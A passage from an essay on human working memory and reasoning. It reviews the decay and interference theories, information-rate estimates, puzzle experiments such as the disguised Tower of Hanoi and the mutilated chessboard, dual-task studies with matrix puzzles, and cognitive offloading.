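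Number words might interfere with letters more than digits do, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the positions of squares on a screen. People recalled 63% of these lists correctly when reading number words and 84% when reading digits. It is hard to see why reading "three" instead of "3" would interfere more with memory for a square's position. This is good evidence for decay, because the difference has no obvious explanation in terms of interference alone, setting aside explanations in which people can't refresh the items.

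The two camps also disagree about what decay implies. In *Further evidence against decay in working memory*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2014) argue that if refreshing doesn't fully repair the damage from each operation, the damage must build up, so more operations should cause more forgetting even at a steady pace. They found no such effect and took this as evidence against decay.

Barrouillet and Camos reply that all the items fade at once, whereas people refresh them one at a time. Suppose someone tries to remember six letters but has time to refresh only four after each operation. The other two soon disappear. The remaining four fade and recover repeatedly, so the person still has four letters after ten more operations. At a higher load they might keep only three, but the number they keep still wouldn't depend on how many operations they did.

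The reply works if people concentrate on the letters they can save. If they spread their refreshing evenly over all six, every letter gets a little weaker each time. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* (Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2012) discusses a computer version of the model that did forget more after more operations when the load was high. So the missing effect counts against some versions of decay but not all. The visual search experiment is harder to explain this way, because each search took longer. A decay theorist would probably have to argue that people could refresh the letters while they searched.

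Decay is also hard to reconcile with how low the limit on working memory is. Oberauer and colleagues point out that people can typically hold only two or three visual objects even when there is no delay before the test. They also cite an estimate that refreshing takes 50 milliseconds per item. If people could hold only four items because a fifth would fade before it could be refreshed, items would have to vanish within about 200 milliseconds. But a single simple decision takes longer than that and doesn't wipe out visual memory.

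The case against decay is weaker for visual material. Souza and Oberauer (2014) note that people are worse at recognizing hard-to-name characters after longer delays. This may be because a longer delay makes the latest trial harder to tell apart from the one before. Researchers can control for this by lengthening the gap between trials in proportion to the delay. In two studies of memory for colours, doing so removed the effect of delay, but experiments with letters and unfamiliar characters suggested that some decay remained.

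Decay and interference may well both occur. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) found that time had very small effects on short-term memory and that interference had much larger ones. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* includes both, and notes that supporters of decay don't deny interference, so the dispute is about whether decay exists. For a running total in mental arithmetic, which people probably hold mostly in words, the evidence suggests that interference causes most of the forgetting.

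### What a faster reasoner would forget

Suppose a solver works at their own pace, and all their mental operations, including refreshing, become *k* times faster while items still decay at their old rate. This selective speed-up makes each operation *k* times shorter, so items fade only 1/*k* as much during it. The solver also repairs any given amount of fading *k* times faster. Together, these effects cut the time needed to refresh an item to 1/*k*² of what it was. The gaps between operations are *k* times shorter, but the solver can still refresh *k* times as many items in each gap. A twofold speed-up would let someone who could keep three items keep six.

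This calculation assumes that items fade at a steady rate and that nothing else limits how many a person can hold. The second assumption is almost certainly wrong, because people can hold only a few objects even without a delay. The doubling is therefore better read as the most that decay theory allows than as a forecast.

The earlier result for a uniform speed-up still holds when refreshing is included. Refreshing and the gaps both become *k* times shorter, so the solver can refresh the same number of items. The solver therefore makes the same errors but finishes sooner.

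If interference causes the forgetting, neither a selective nor a uniform speed-up would reduce it, because items don't fade with time. A solver who works through the same steps at any pace has the same digits interfering with 282 and loses it just as often.

A uniform doubling of speed can improve recall when the outside world sets the pace. In the earlier example, digits arrive once a second and each judgement takes half a second. At double speed, a judgement takes a quarter of a second and leaves three quarters free. Items fade twice as fast, but refreshing one takes an eighth of a second rather than a quarter, so the person can keep six items instead of two. For them, it is as if the digits were arriving every two seconds. An interference theorist would also expect better recall, because the person has more time to clear out old digits. But a person who can't refresh their memory during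 the wait may do worse, as in the slow calculator example.

| Cause of forgetting | Type of speed-up | Solver sets the pace | Outside world sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Selective | Fewer items lost | Fewer items lost |
| Decay | Uniform | No change | Fewer lost if the solver can refresh them, possibly more if not |
| Interference | Either | No change | Fewer lost if the solver uses the gaps to clear out old material |
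| Shared resource | Either | No change | No clear gain |

The last row covers the theory that storage and processing draw on the same limited resource. The amount left for storage depends on how much an operation needs at any moment. An operation that needs half of the resource leaves the other half for storage, whether it lasts one second or two. Oberauer and colleagues think the theory has no good explanation for why free time improves memory, which is a reason to doubt this row.

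Some theorists give time a role without assuming decay. Ecker and Lewandowsky describe a model called SIMPLE, in which people confuse memories that are close together in time relative to how long ago they formed. Two events a minute apart are as easy to distinguish after ten minutes as two events an hour apart are after ten hours. If a faster solver goes through the whole problem in half the time, every interval shrinks equally and the confusions stay the same.

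When people work at their own pace, faster thinking alone saves intermediate results only if the speed-up is selective and items decay. Since the evidence for decay is weakest for verbal material, a selective speed-up would probably save fewer running totals than the simple example of 282 lasting 6 seconds suggests. It might help more with unfamiliar shapes or diagrams.

Faster thinking still reduces the time lost to forgetting. A solver who forgets 282 can work it out again, and one who thinks ten times faster can do so in a tenth of the time.

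### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024, published in *Neuron* in 2025), Zheng and Meister estimate that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They estimate that our senses take in about a billion bits per second.

A person's information rate is based on how many different outcomes they could have produced in a given time, allowing for the fact that some are more likely than others. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

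The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it in about 7.3. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. If moving the cube were much harder than perceiving it, the solver should have spent far longer on moving it than on studying it.

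Zheng and Meister also use memory competitions to test whether storage is the bottleneck. One champion memorized the order of a 52-card deck in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second, and recalled it after a five-minute wait. Another memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that having to remember things for longer doesn't change the rate very much. But memory champions train themselves to turn cards and digits into familiar images, so their results may reflect chunking and long-term memory more than ordinary working memory.

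The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how long people saw a stimulus and how uncertain they were about what it would be. They estimated a lower capacity, 3 to 4 bits per second, for selecting and prioritizing information.

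Some people have objected that certain memories seem far too detailed for such a low rate. Zheng and Meister discuss a report of someone who could memorize an image of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, which would require nearly 100 bits per second. They doubt the report because nobody seems to have confirmed it, and they note that even 100 bits per second would be tiny compared with what the eye takes in.

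The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but raised a different objection, that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Whether they do depends partly on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. A walker constantly makes small muscle adjustments, and counting each of them gives a much higher rate than counting only where the walker goes.

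The same rule makes the estimate a poor measure of problem-solving. Suppose a chess player thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 35 legal moves. The choice carries about 5 bits, so the rate is less than 0.01 bits per second, even if the player considered hundreds of positions, because the calculation counts only the move. Dividing a computer's data rate by 10 therefore wouldn't show how much faster the computer thinks.

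The estimate also doesn't explain why people are slow. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate they estimate for a whole person, and the brain has billions of neurons. They consider it an open question why we can think about only one thing at a time. Until someone answers it, we can't tell whether a reasoner built like a human would gain more from running each operation faster or from running several at once.

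## Experiments that change how a problem is represented

Many experiments on problem-solving change a problem's form while keeping its logic fixed. Rewriting 47 × 86 in Roman numerals, as XLVII × LXXXVI, is a change of this kind. The answer is still 4,042, but the usual school method no longer works, because it relies on the 8 in 86 standing for eighty, and Roman numerals don't use position in that way.

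### The Tower of Hanoi in disguise

In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared several versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. Each had a different story but the same 27 arrangements and the same legal moves between them. The hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. A theory based only on the branching factor and the number of steps would predict no difference.

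Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, describe two of the disguises. In "Monster Move" puzzles, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to each other, so the monsters replace the pegs and the globes replace the disks. In "Monster Change" puzzles, each monster keeps its globe but changes the globe's size. Either way, every monster must end up with a globe of its own size. The rules for changing a globe are:

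- Only one globe can change size at a time.
- If two monsters have globes of the same size, only the larger monster can change its globe.
- A monster can't give its globe the same size as a larger monster's globe.

This problem is equivalent to the Tower of Hanoi, though that isn't obvious. Each monster corresponds to a disk, and the size of its globe corresponds to the peg the disk is on. Two monsters with globes of the same size are like two disks on one peg, where only the upper disk can move. The largest monster corresponds to the smallest disk, which can always move.

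Suppose the large monster starts with a medium globe, the medium monster with a small one and the small monster with a large one. The shortest solution takes five moves:

| Move | Large monster's globe | Medium monster's globe | Small monster's globe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Medium | Small | Large |
| 1 | Large | Small | Large |
| 2 | Large | Medium | Large |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | Large |
| 4 | Medium | Medium | Small |
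| 5 | Large | Medium | Small |

The medium monster needs a medium globe but can't have one while the large monster does, so the large monster has to change its globe first. The small monster is then stuck, because its globe is now the same size as the large monster's. The large monster has to change its globe again, even though it was already the right size.

With real pegs, a player can't pull a disk out from under another, and can see at once whether a disk would land on a smaller one. In Monster Change, the player has to remember the rules, imagine the globe at its new size, and keep that image in mind while comparing it with the other globes.

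Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon measured this burden by briefly showing people a single move and asking whether it was legal. In the Monster Move puzzle, people answered fairly quickly when they had to compare two globes held by the same monster, and more slowly when different monsters held them. The comparisons in Monster Change were harder still. But these differences were too small to explain why some whole puzzles took so much longer than others.

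Kotovsky and Kushmerick think planning explains why some versions of the puzzles were harder than others. People solved the puzzles in two phases. For most of the time they moved slowly, broke rules and ended up as far from the goal as when they started. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution. This second phase was about equally fast in every version, so the difference in difficulty came from the first.

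In the last five moves, people typically paused before the first move and made the second quickly, then paused before the third and made the last two quickly. This timing suggests that they had begun to plan moves in pairs, with one move to clear the way and one to use the opening, as in moves 1 and 2 of the table. Before that, they made such pairs no more often than chance, even when the situation called for one. On this account, the rules at first take up so much working memory that people can't plan even two moves ahead. With practice, each rule takes up much less, and planning becomes possible.

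To check that this explanation could work, Kotovsky and Kushmerick wrote a computer model with a working memory of about five chunks. An unpractised rule takes up four or five chunks in Monster Change and three or four in Monster Move, while a practised rule takes up one. A five-chunk rule leaves no room for the globes, whereas a practised rule leaves four chunks for the globes, their positions and the next subgoal.

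The model behaved somewhat like a person. On one Monster Change puzzle, it averaged 12 legal and 10 illegal moves, compared with 13 and 10 for people. Across four puzzles, its choices of move had an average correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. However, Kotovsky and Kushmerick chose the five-chunk limit themselves and made the Monster Change rules harder for the model to learn. The match shows that a small working memory could produce this behaviour, but another cause might too. They mention John Anderson's argument that people choose a simple strategy at first because planning takes more effort, not because they are nearly unable to plan.

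People made an average of about 28 moves, legal and illegal, on the Monster Change puzzles and 24 on the Monster Move puzzles. In earlier experiments, Monster Change took about twice as long as Monster Move. If that was also true here, most of the extra time must have come from slower moves, since people made only slightly more moves on Monster Change.

A person who thought 16 times faster could solve the hardest disguised version of the puzzle about as quickly as an ordinary person solves the original. Redrawing the monsters as disks and pegs would achieve the same result without faster thinking. Even a partial change of form can help a lot. In an experiment described in *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move the pieces on a screen solved a Monster Change puzzle in half the time of people who used paper and pencil. People with paper could already write down each arrangement, so the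 benefit probably came from more than extra storage.

With only 27 arrangements, even someone who plans badly will eventually find the answer by chance, so the disguise mostly slows people down. In a much larger puzzle, as with the ten-digit multiplication, it might keep them from ever finishing.

### How many variables people can relate at once

Checking a monster's move is hard partly because the player has to compare the sizes of several globes together, not just remember each one. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue that the limit on human thought should be measured by how many variables a person can relate in a single step, rather than by the number of separate items, as Miller measured it. "Anna is taller than Ben" relates two variables, "Anna introduced Ben to Carol" relates three, and a proportion such as 2/3 = 6/9 relates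 four.

Graeme Halford and three colleagues later tested the limit with graphs of statistical interactions, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the other. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points with food and by 4 points without it, the drug and food have an interaction of 10 − 4 = 6 points. If the interaction is 6 points for women but 2 for men, the drug, food and sex have a three-way interaction of 6 − 2 = 4 points.

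People had to interpret graphs like this with different numbers of variables. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance. They also became much less confident as the interactions grew more complex, according to an announcement by the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked.

More variables also mean more to read. If each variable has two values, there are 8 combinations to compare with three variables, 16 with four and 32 with five. The extra reading could explain some of the slowdown between three and four variables. It explains less convincingly why people could only guess with five, because reading 32 numbers is tedious but anyone willing can do it.

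Halford and his colleagues chose interactions because, unlike most problems, they are difficult to break into smaller parts. The researchers describe two ways to reduce the number of variables a person handles at once. In "segmentation", a person works on a few variables at a time, as in the school method of multiplication. In "conceptual chunking", a person combines several variables into one. Someone who thinks of a car's speed as 60 miles an hour handles one variable instead of both distance and time. Chunking makes some information unavailable, because a person can't tell from the speed alone how far the car has gone.

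A person with a pencil can find the size of even a five-way interaction by repeated subtraction. The 32 numbers form 16 pairs, which give 16 differences. These form 8 pairs, and so on down to a single number, for a total of 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. So an ordinary person can calculate something they can't take in all at once, provided they know the method and can write down the intermediate results. They may still not understand the answer, since few people could explain in plain words what a five-way interaction of 4 means.

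If Halford is right, a faster reasoner with the same limit would get through the 31 subtractions sooner but would not grasp a five-way interaction any better. A reasoner who could relate five variables at once might not need the procedure. Halford's limit of about four variables and Cowan's limit of about four chunks apply to different things, so the similar numbers are only weak evidence of a link. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) lists several competing accounts of what limits working memory. Some put the limit on separate objects, others on the number of relations between objects, and others on the size of the whole structure that the relations form.

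Outside the laboratory, people who face too many variables may simplify the task rather than guess at random. According to the university's announcement, a worker who leaves out some aspects of a task in this way may make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way.

### Possibilities that people leave out

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird based a theory of reasoning on omissions of this kind. He proposed that people reason by building "mental models", each representing one way things could be if the statements they have heard are true.

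Suppose a lamp is to the left of a clock, and the clock is to the left of a vase. Only one order fits, so a single mental model is enough to show that the lamp is to the left of the vase. Now suppose the lamp and the vase are both to the left of the clock. Two orders fit, so the lamp could be on either side of the vase. Someone who pictures only one order may think they know which side it is on. Experiments with such problems have generally found that people take longer and make more errors when a problem needs several models.

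Johnson-Laird also argued that each model is incomplete, because people usually represent what is true in a possibility and leave out what is false. This saves effort and often does no harm, but in certain problems it leads most people to the same wrong answer. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues call these errors illusory inferences.

In one well-known example, a person learns that exactly one of these three statements about a hand of cards is true:

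1. There is a king in the hand, or an ace, or both.
2. There is a queen in the hand, or an ace, or both.
3. There is a jack in the hand, or a ten, or both.

Most people say yes when asked whether there could be an ace in the hand. They consider the first statement, see that an ace would make it true, and stop. The second statement seems to confirm their answer.

But an ace is impossible, because it would make the first two statements true, and only one of the three can be true. If the first statement is the true one, the other two are false, so the hand contains no queen, ace, jack or ten. The first statement requires a king or an ace, so the hand must contain a king. Working through the other two statements in the same way gives the last column of this table.

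| True statement | What people tend to picture | Which of these cards the hand can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | King; ace; king and ace | King |
| 2 | Queen; ace; queen and ace | Queen |
| 3 | Jack; ten; jack and ten | Jack; ten; jack and ten |

The correct column has five entries and the incorrect one has nine, so people can't be making this mistake just because the right answer contains too many possibilities to hold in mind. Working memory may still contribute, because the solver has to treat one statement as true while working out what follows from the other two being false. But someone with plenty of working memory who habitually ignored false statements would make the same mistake, and a faster thinker with the same habit would make it sooner.

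Changing the form of a problem can make the missing possibilities easier to notice. Suppose that Ann is in Paris or Ben is in Rome, or both, and that Ann is in Madrid or Carl is in Oslo, or both. Ann can't be in Paris and Madrid at once, so Ben must be in Rome or Carl in Oslo, or both. In 1993, Malcolm Bauer and Johnson-Laird gave people problems of this kind, either in words or as diagrams that laid out the alternatives. People who had the diagrams drew more correct conclusions and reached them faster. Since both improved, they can't simply have been trading accuracy for speed.

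Rival theorists object that such results can be explained without mental models. Some think people reason with a mental logic, applying rules to the form of sentences without picturing possibilities. A problem that needs more models often needs a longer chain of rules too, so under both theories people should be slower and less accurate on it. Others think people judge how probable a conclusion is rather than whether it must be true. Chuderski mentions mental models and this kind of probabilistic reasoning as two candidates for a single mechanism behind different sorts of reasoning, and leaves the question open.

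Mental logic has trouble explaining illusory inferences, because valid rules, correctly applied, never lead from true statements to a false conclusion. A defender of the theory could reply that people misread the problem. "Exactly one of these statements is true" is odd to say about a hand of cards, and someone might take the statements as three separate hints, in which case an ace would be possible. The reply is plausible, but a person who misreads a problem also represents it wrongly. The remedy would be clearer wording, and more working memory might not help.

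### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 32 dominoes can cover the board. If someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

Most people start by trying to place dominoes, though no layout covers the damaged board. The intact board has 12,988,816 complete coverings, so it seems reasonable to expect that the damaged board has at least one. People who try often get close, then find that the two squares left over aren't next to each other. One failure doesn't show that the next attempt will fail, and there are too many layouts to check by hand.

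The colours of the squares let a solver quickly see that 31 dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

This argument replaces a vast search with a comparison between 30 and 32. It works just as well on a board with a thousand squares on each side, where even a very fast computer could not try every layout. Counting colours also needs very little working memory, whereas trying layouts requires the solver to keep track of dozens of dominoes.

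The hard part is thinking of the colours. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied this in 1990 by giving people boards that made the pairing of squares more or less obvious. One board was blank, while another had the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People solved the problem faster when the pairing was more obvious, although the layout of the squares and the dominoes was the same.

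Kaplan and Simon explained the solution as the result of a second search, for a new way to represent the problem. *What makes an insight problem?* describes their argument that people use rules of thumb to narrow this search, and notes that accounts of this kind have otherwise made little progress in explaining insight. One useful rule of thumb is to look for whatever stays the same across failed attempts. Whenever a person places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same colour, and someone who notices this has nearly solved the problem.

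Working memory could matter here, since a person can only notice what two failures have in common if they remember the first during the second. Speed could help too, by producing more failures to learn from, but a reasoner who never looked for a pattern would gain almost nothing from better memory or more speed.

Knowledge also helps. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) compared chess experts with other people on this problem. The experts did better and had a weaker "Aha!" experience. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that chess players were also faster, less surprised by the solution and more certain of it. But on a puzzle about eight coins, where chess knowledge was no use, they did no better than other people.

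That comparison makes it hard to credit the chess players' success to a larger working memory or faster thinking, since either should have helped with the coins too. A more likely reason is that chess players already think about the colours of squares. They know, for instance, that a bishop can travel diagonally from one corner to the opposite one, and that it always stays on squares of the same colour. Other experiments that change a problem's form raise the same doubt, because a new form may make a problem easier either by reducing the load on working memory or by reminding people of something they know.

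### Leaving things out on purpose

Counting colours works because it leaves out nearly everything about the board. An incomplete representation can therefore be good if it leaves out the right things. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) argue in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people simplify problems deliberately and are good at choosing what to ignore.

Ho and colleagues asked people to move a dot through an on-screen maze. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, all in plain view. When planning a route, a person could consider all, some or none of the seven obstacles. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible selections, which the researchers call "construals".

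They score each construal by how well a plan based on it works in the real maze, minus a cost for every obstacle it includes:

value of a construal = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of obstacles considered.

Each step through the maze also subtracts one point from the score. Suppose a person who considers no obstacles plans a route straight into obstacle A and gets stuck. Considering A alone leads to a 12-step route that also avoids the other six obstacles, which scores −12 − 1 = −13. Considering all seven gives the same route but scores −12 − 7 = −19. The best representation therefore contains only A. It is inaccurate, but it produces as good a plan as a complete representation would.

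The researchers tested people's awareness of the obstacles afterwards to find out which ones they had included. In the first experiment, 161 people went through 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to obstacles that scored higher under the rule. The same was true when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, so that they had to plan the whole route in advance.

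Because people might simply remember the obstacles they pass, the researchers designed mazes in which an important obstacle was far from the best route. An obstacle can be both important and far from the route if it blocks a tempting shortcut, since a person who takes the obstacle into account never goes near it. Seventy-eight people saw pairs of possible obstacles and chose the one they thought had been in the maze. Their accuracy and confidence again followed the scoring rule.

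Two other groups helped separate the effects of planning from those of looking and moving. One group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing a different task. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. What these groups remembered did not fully explain the planners' memories. In another version, obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the relevant ones and look at them for longer.

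A more sceptical reading is that people search through possible routes in the ordinary way and remember whichever obstacles the search runs into. Ho and colleagues compared their theory with ten alternative predictors, including several based on search and on distance from the route. Their theory was the most useful or second most useful predictor in all nine sets of measurements. This is good evidence that people represent the relevant obstacles more strongly, but weaker evidence that they choose the representation before planning, because all of the measures are indirect.

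The theory also doesn't explain how people decide what to ignore, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. To find the best construal, their program makes a plan for each of the 128 selections and tests it in the real maze, which is far more work than making one plan with all seven obstacles. People must have some easier method, but the experiments don't show what it is. The mazes were small and fully visible, so a quick look may have been enough. In a scientific problem, nobody can see all the obstacles at once, and a person may not discover that they left out the wrong one until the plan has failed.

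The scoring rule suggests when a larger working memory would be useful. If the penalty for considering each obstacle were smaller, the best construal would sometimes include more of them. This would change nothing in the example with obstacle A, because considering that one obstacle already leads to the best route. It would help in mazes where considering a sixth or seventh obstacle shortens the route by less than the current penalty.

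## Experiments that load, relieve or train working memory

Redrawing a puzzle can change more than the load on working memory. To isolate its effect, researchers can keep the puzzle the same and vary how much working memory people have available. They can occupy part of it with a second task, let people store information outside their heads, or try to enlarge it through practice.

### Reasoning while doing something else

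In a dual-task experiment, people solve problems while doing a second task that uses working memory. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 might have to repeat "one, two, three, four" aloud, which occupies the phonological loop and makes it hard to rehearse the partial product 282 (47 × 6).

Other tasks occupy other parts of working memory. Pressing keys in a fixed pattern occupies the visuospatial sketchpad. To occupy the central executive, researchers often ask people to say numbers in a random order. This is hard because people have to notice and avoid habitual runs such as "four, five, six".

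Hagemann and colleagues review several experiments of this kind. In one from 1974, Baddeley and Hitch had people judge whether sentences correctly described the order of two letters. For example, "A is not preceded by B" is true of AB. While judging, people repeated the word "the", counted from one to six over and over, or repeated six random digits. They took longer to judge the sentences when what they had to say was more complex, and this complexity accounted for about 45% of the variation in their reasoning times.

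Three later studies used other kinds of reasoning. Gilhooly and colleagues (1993) used syllogisms, such as "All A are B; all B are C; therefore?" Klauer and colleagues (1997) used problems about which shapes were present or how they were arranged. Rao and Baddeley (2013) used the Standard Progressive Matrices, a fairly easy matrix test. The percentages in the table show how much of the variation in accuracy or time the second task explained.

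| Reasoning task | Second task | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Saying 1 to 5 in random order | 6% | 15% |
| Problems about shapes | Saying 1 to 9 in random order | 35% | 38% |
| Problems about shapes | Repeating 1 to 5 in order | 8% | 77% |
| Problems about shapes | Tapping keys in a set order | 9% | No effect |
| Easier matrix test | Counting backwards in twos, or repeating a number | 5% | 30% |

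Generating random numbers made people slower and less accurate. Simpler tasks had less consistent effects. Repeating numbers in order didn't affect syllogisms, but it greatly slowed people on the problems about shapes. Hagemann and colleagues find this last result puzzling because it doesn't fit the rest of the literature.

On the easier matrix test, counting backwards mostly slowed people down. They still solved most of the puzzles, and their error rates varied a little between conditions, but no two conditions differed reliably.

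### Random numbers and matrix puzzles

Hagemann and colleagues tested whether working memory causes differences in fluid intelligence. They gave 60 students 18 puzzles from the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder test than the one Rao and Baddeley used. Everyone heard a metronome beating once a second. One group said a random number from 0 to 9 on each beat, another counted repeatedly from 1 to 4, and a third pressed four keys in a circle with their weaker hand. The fourth group ignored the metronome.

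The group saying random numbers solved fewer puzzles than the others, and this difference explained 15% of the variation in scores. The paper's statistics imply that this group solved about three fewer puzzles, between 6 and 7 out of 18 compared with nearly 10. Counting and key-pressing had no detectable effect, but with only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

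The second task had no significant effect on reasoning time either, but the random-number group may still have been slower as well as less accurate. The researchers added up the time each person spent on the puzzles they solved correctly. If the random-number group spent the same total time on a third fewer puzzles, they spent about 50% longer on each.

Hagemann and colleagues use the theory of decay and refreshing to suggest why the load mainly slowed people on one matrix test but made them fail on the other. Generating random numbers takes up time that people would otherwise use to reason and to refresh their memories. On an easy puzzle, they can make up for this by taking longer. A hard puzzle requires them to keep more in mind, and if too much of it fades, taking longer doesn't help. They may realise this quite quickly and give up.

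No one has tested their explanation directly, and the two studies also used different second tasks. If it's right, losing the same amount of working memory affects how long people take to solve easy puzzles and whether they can solve hard ones.

Two more recent experiments, with 65 and 113 people, tested whether a memory load lowers scores more under time pressure. People again scored lower on an intelligence test when they had to remember something else at the same time, but a time limit didn't make the drop larger. If the load lowered scores mainly by using up time, the drop should have been larger when time was short. This suggests that people need working memory for something that extra time can't replace.

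### Was the load heavy enough?

An explained variation of 15% seems small, given that many psychologists consider working memory almost the same as fluid intelligence. One possible reason is that saying random numbers uses only a little working memory, which would leave most of it for the puzzles.

To address this objection, Hagemann and colleagues ran a second experiment with 60 other students, keeping the same four conditions but replacing the matrix puzzles with three span tasks. In one, people saw letters such as A, L, C and had to replace each with the next letter of the alphabet, giving B, M, D. In another, they checked sums while remembering the answers. In the third, they judged whether rotated letters were mirror images while remembering which way each letter pointed.

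The conditions now explained 36%, 48% and 32% of the variation in scores, an average of about 40%. The researchers conclude that the load was heavy and that fluid intelligence must depend on much more than working memory.

The first conclusion is convincing, but comparing 15% with 40% exaggerates the difference. The 15% for the matrix puzzles comes from comparing the random-number group with everyone else. The same comparison gives 17% to 30% for the span tasks, which isn't so far above 15%. The 40% for the span tasks comes from comparing all four groups with one another, which gives 13% for the matrix puzzles.

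However, when the researchers analysed both experiments together, the load affected the span tasks significantly more than the matrix puzzles. Counting and key-pressing also lowered scores on two of the span tasks, so comparing the random-number group with everyone else understates the load's effect on those tasks. The two kinds of test therefore don't measure exactly the same ability, but the experiments don't show precisely how much they differ.

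### Why a loss doesn't measure a gain

Explained variation depends on how the researchers set up the experiment. By the formula that gives 15%, a load that lowered scores by six puzzles instead of three would have explained over 40%. If half the students had said random numbers, rather than a quarter, the same three-puzzle drop would have explained about 20%. So the 15% is specific to this experiment and isn't the share of intelligence that comes from working memory.

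The number of puzzles lost is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how many a person would gain from having more working memory. Suppose a test has ten puzzles that require holding three things in mind, six that require four, and two that require five. A person who can hold four things solves 16 of them. They would solve six fewer if they could hold only three things, but just two more if they could hold five. If most of the puzzles required holding five things, the gain would be larger than the loss.

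Saying random numbers also does more than fill up memory. The person has to choose a number, remember which ones they have used recently and resist familiar sequences, while switching back and forth to the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that people solve fewer puzzles when they have less control over their attention, but not what would happen if they kept full control and could hold less information in memory. Matrix puzzles may not be a good test of storage anyway, because the figures stay on the screen.

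### Storing things outside the head

"Cognitive offloading" is psychologists' term for physical actions that reduce mental work, such as writing a note or setting an alarm. The usual definition comes from Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* lists research on offloading in activities including mental arithmetic, navigation, spatial reasoning and problem-solving.

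Offloading helps when the task is just to remember something. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, found that people did better on a memory test for letters when they could store the letters externally. For problem-solving, it's more useful to know how much people gain when they can store intermediate results but still have to work them out.

Domnick, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by...*, tested this with matrix puzzles that each combined three rules. One rule might add the lines in the first two cells of a row to produce the third, another might subtract circles, and the last might keep only the squares that appeared in just one of the first two cells. People had to apply all three rules to fill in the missing cell.

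In one version, students built their answer on the screen as they worked, so they could put lines in place and then forget about them. In the other, they had to work out the whole answer in their heads and could enter it only after the puzzle disappeared. All 84 students did 16 puzzles in each version, with up to 90 seconds to solve each one.

Participants got an average of 28.9 out of 48 rules right when they could build the answer as they went, and 26.2 when they couldn't, so relieving their memory let them solve about 10% more rules. The true benefit may be a little larger, because people who built their answers on the screen had to finish within the 90 seconds, while the others could take as long as they liked to enter theirs.

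Domnick and colleagues also measured how many colours, shapes or orientations each person could remember from a brief display. This capacity was about equally related to performance in both versions of the matrix puzzles, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27. The relationship would have been weaker in the version where people could build the answer on the screen if people with low capacity did badly because they lost partial solutions.

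One explanation is that capacity matters earlier, when people are comparing cells and looking for the rules. Another is that three partial solutions are too few to cause much difficulty. People could hold about three colours on average but only about two unfamiliar shapes, so the puzzles were probably near the limit for many of them. Puzzles with five or six rules would be a better test. However, *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* notes that the link between working memory and success on matrix puzzles doesn't consistently get stronger with more rules, which makes the second explanation less likely.

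External storage should help much more with problems that have many intermediate results. In long multiplication, losing any one of them can make the answer wrong, whereas someone who forgets part of a matrix puzzle still gets credit for the other rules. A 10% improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much paper would help in a twenty-step calculation.

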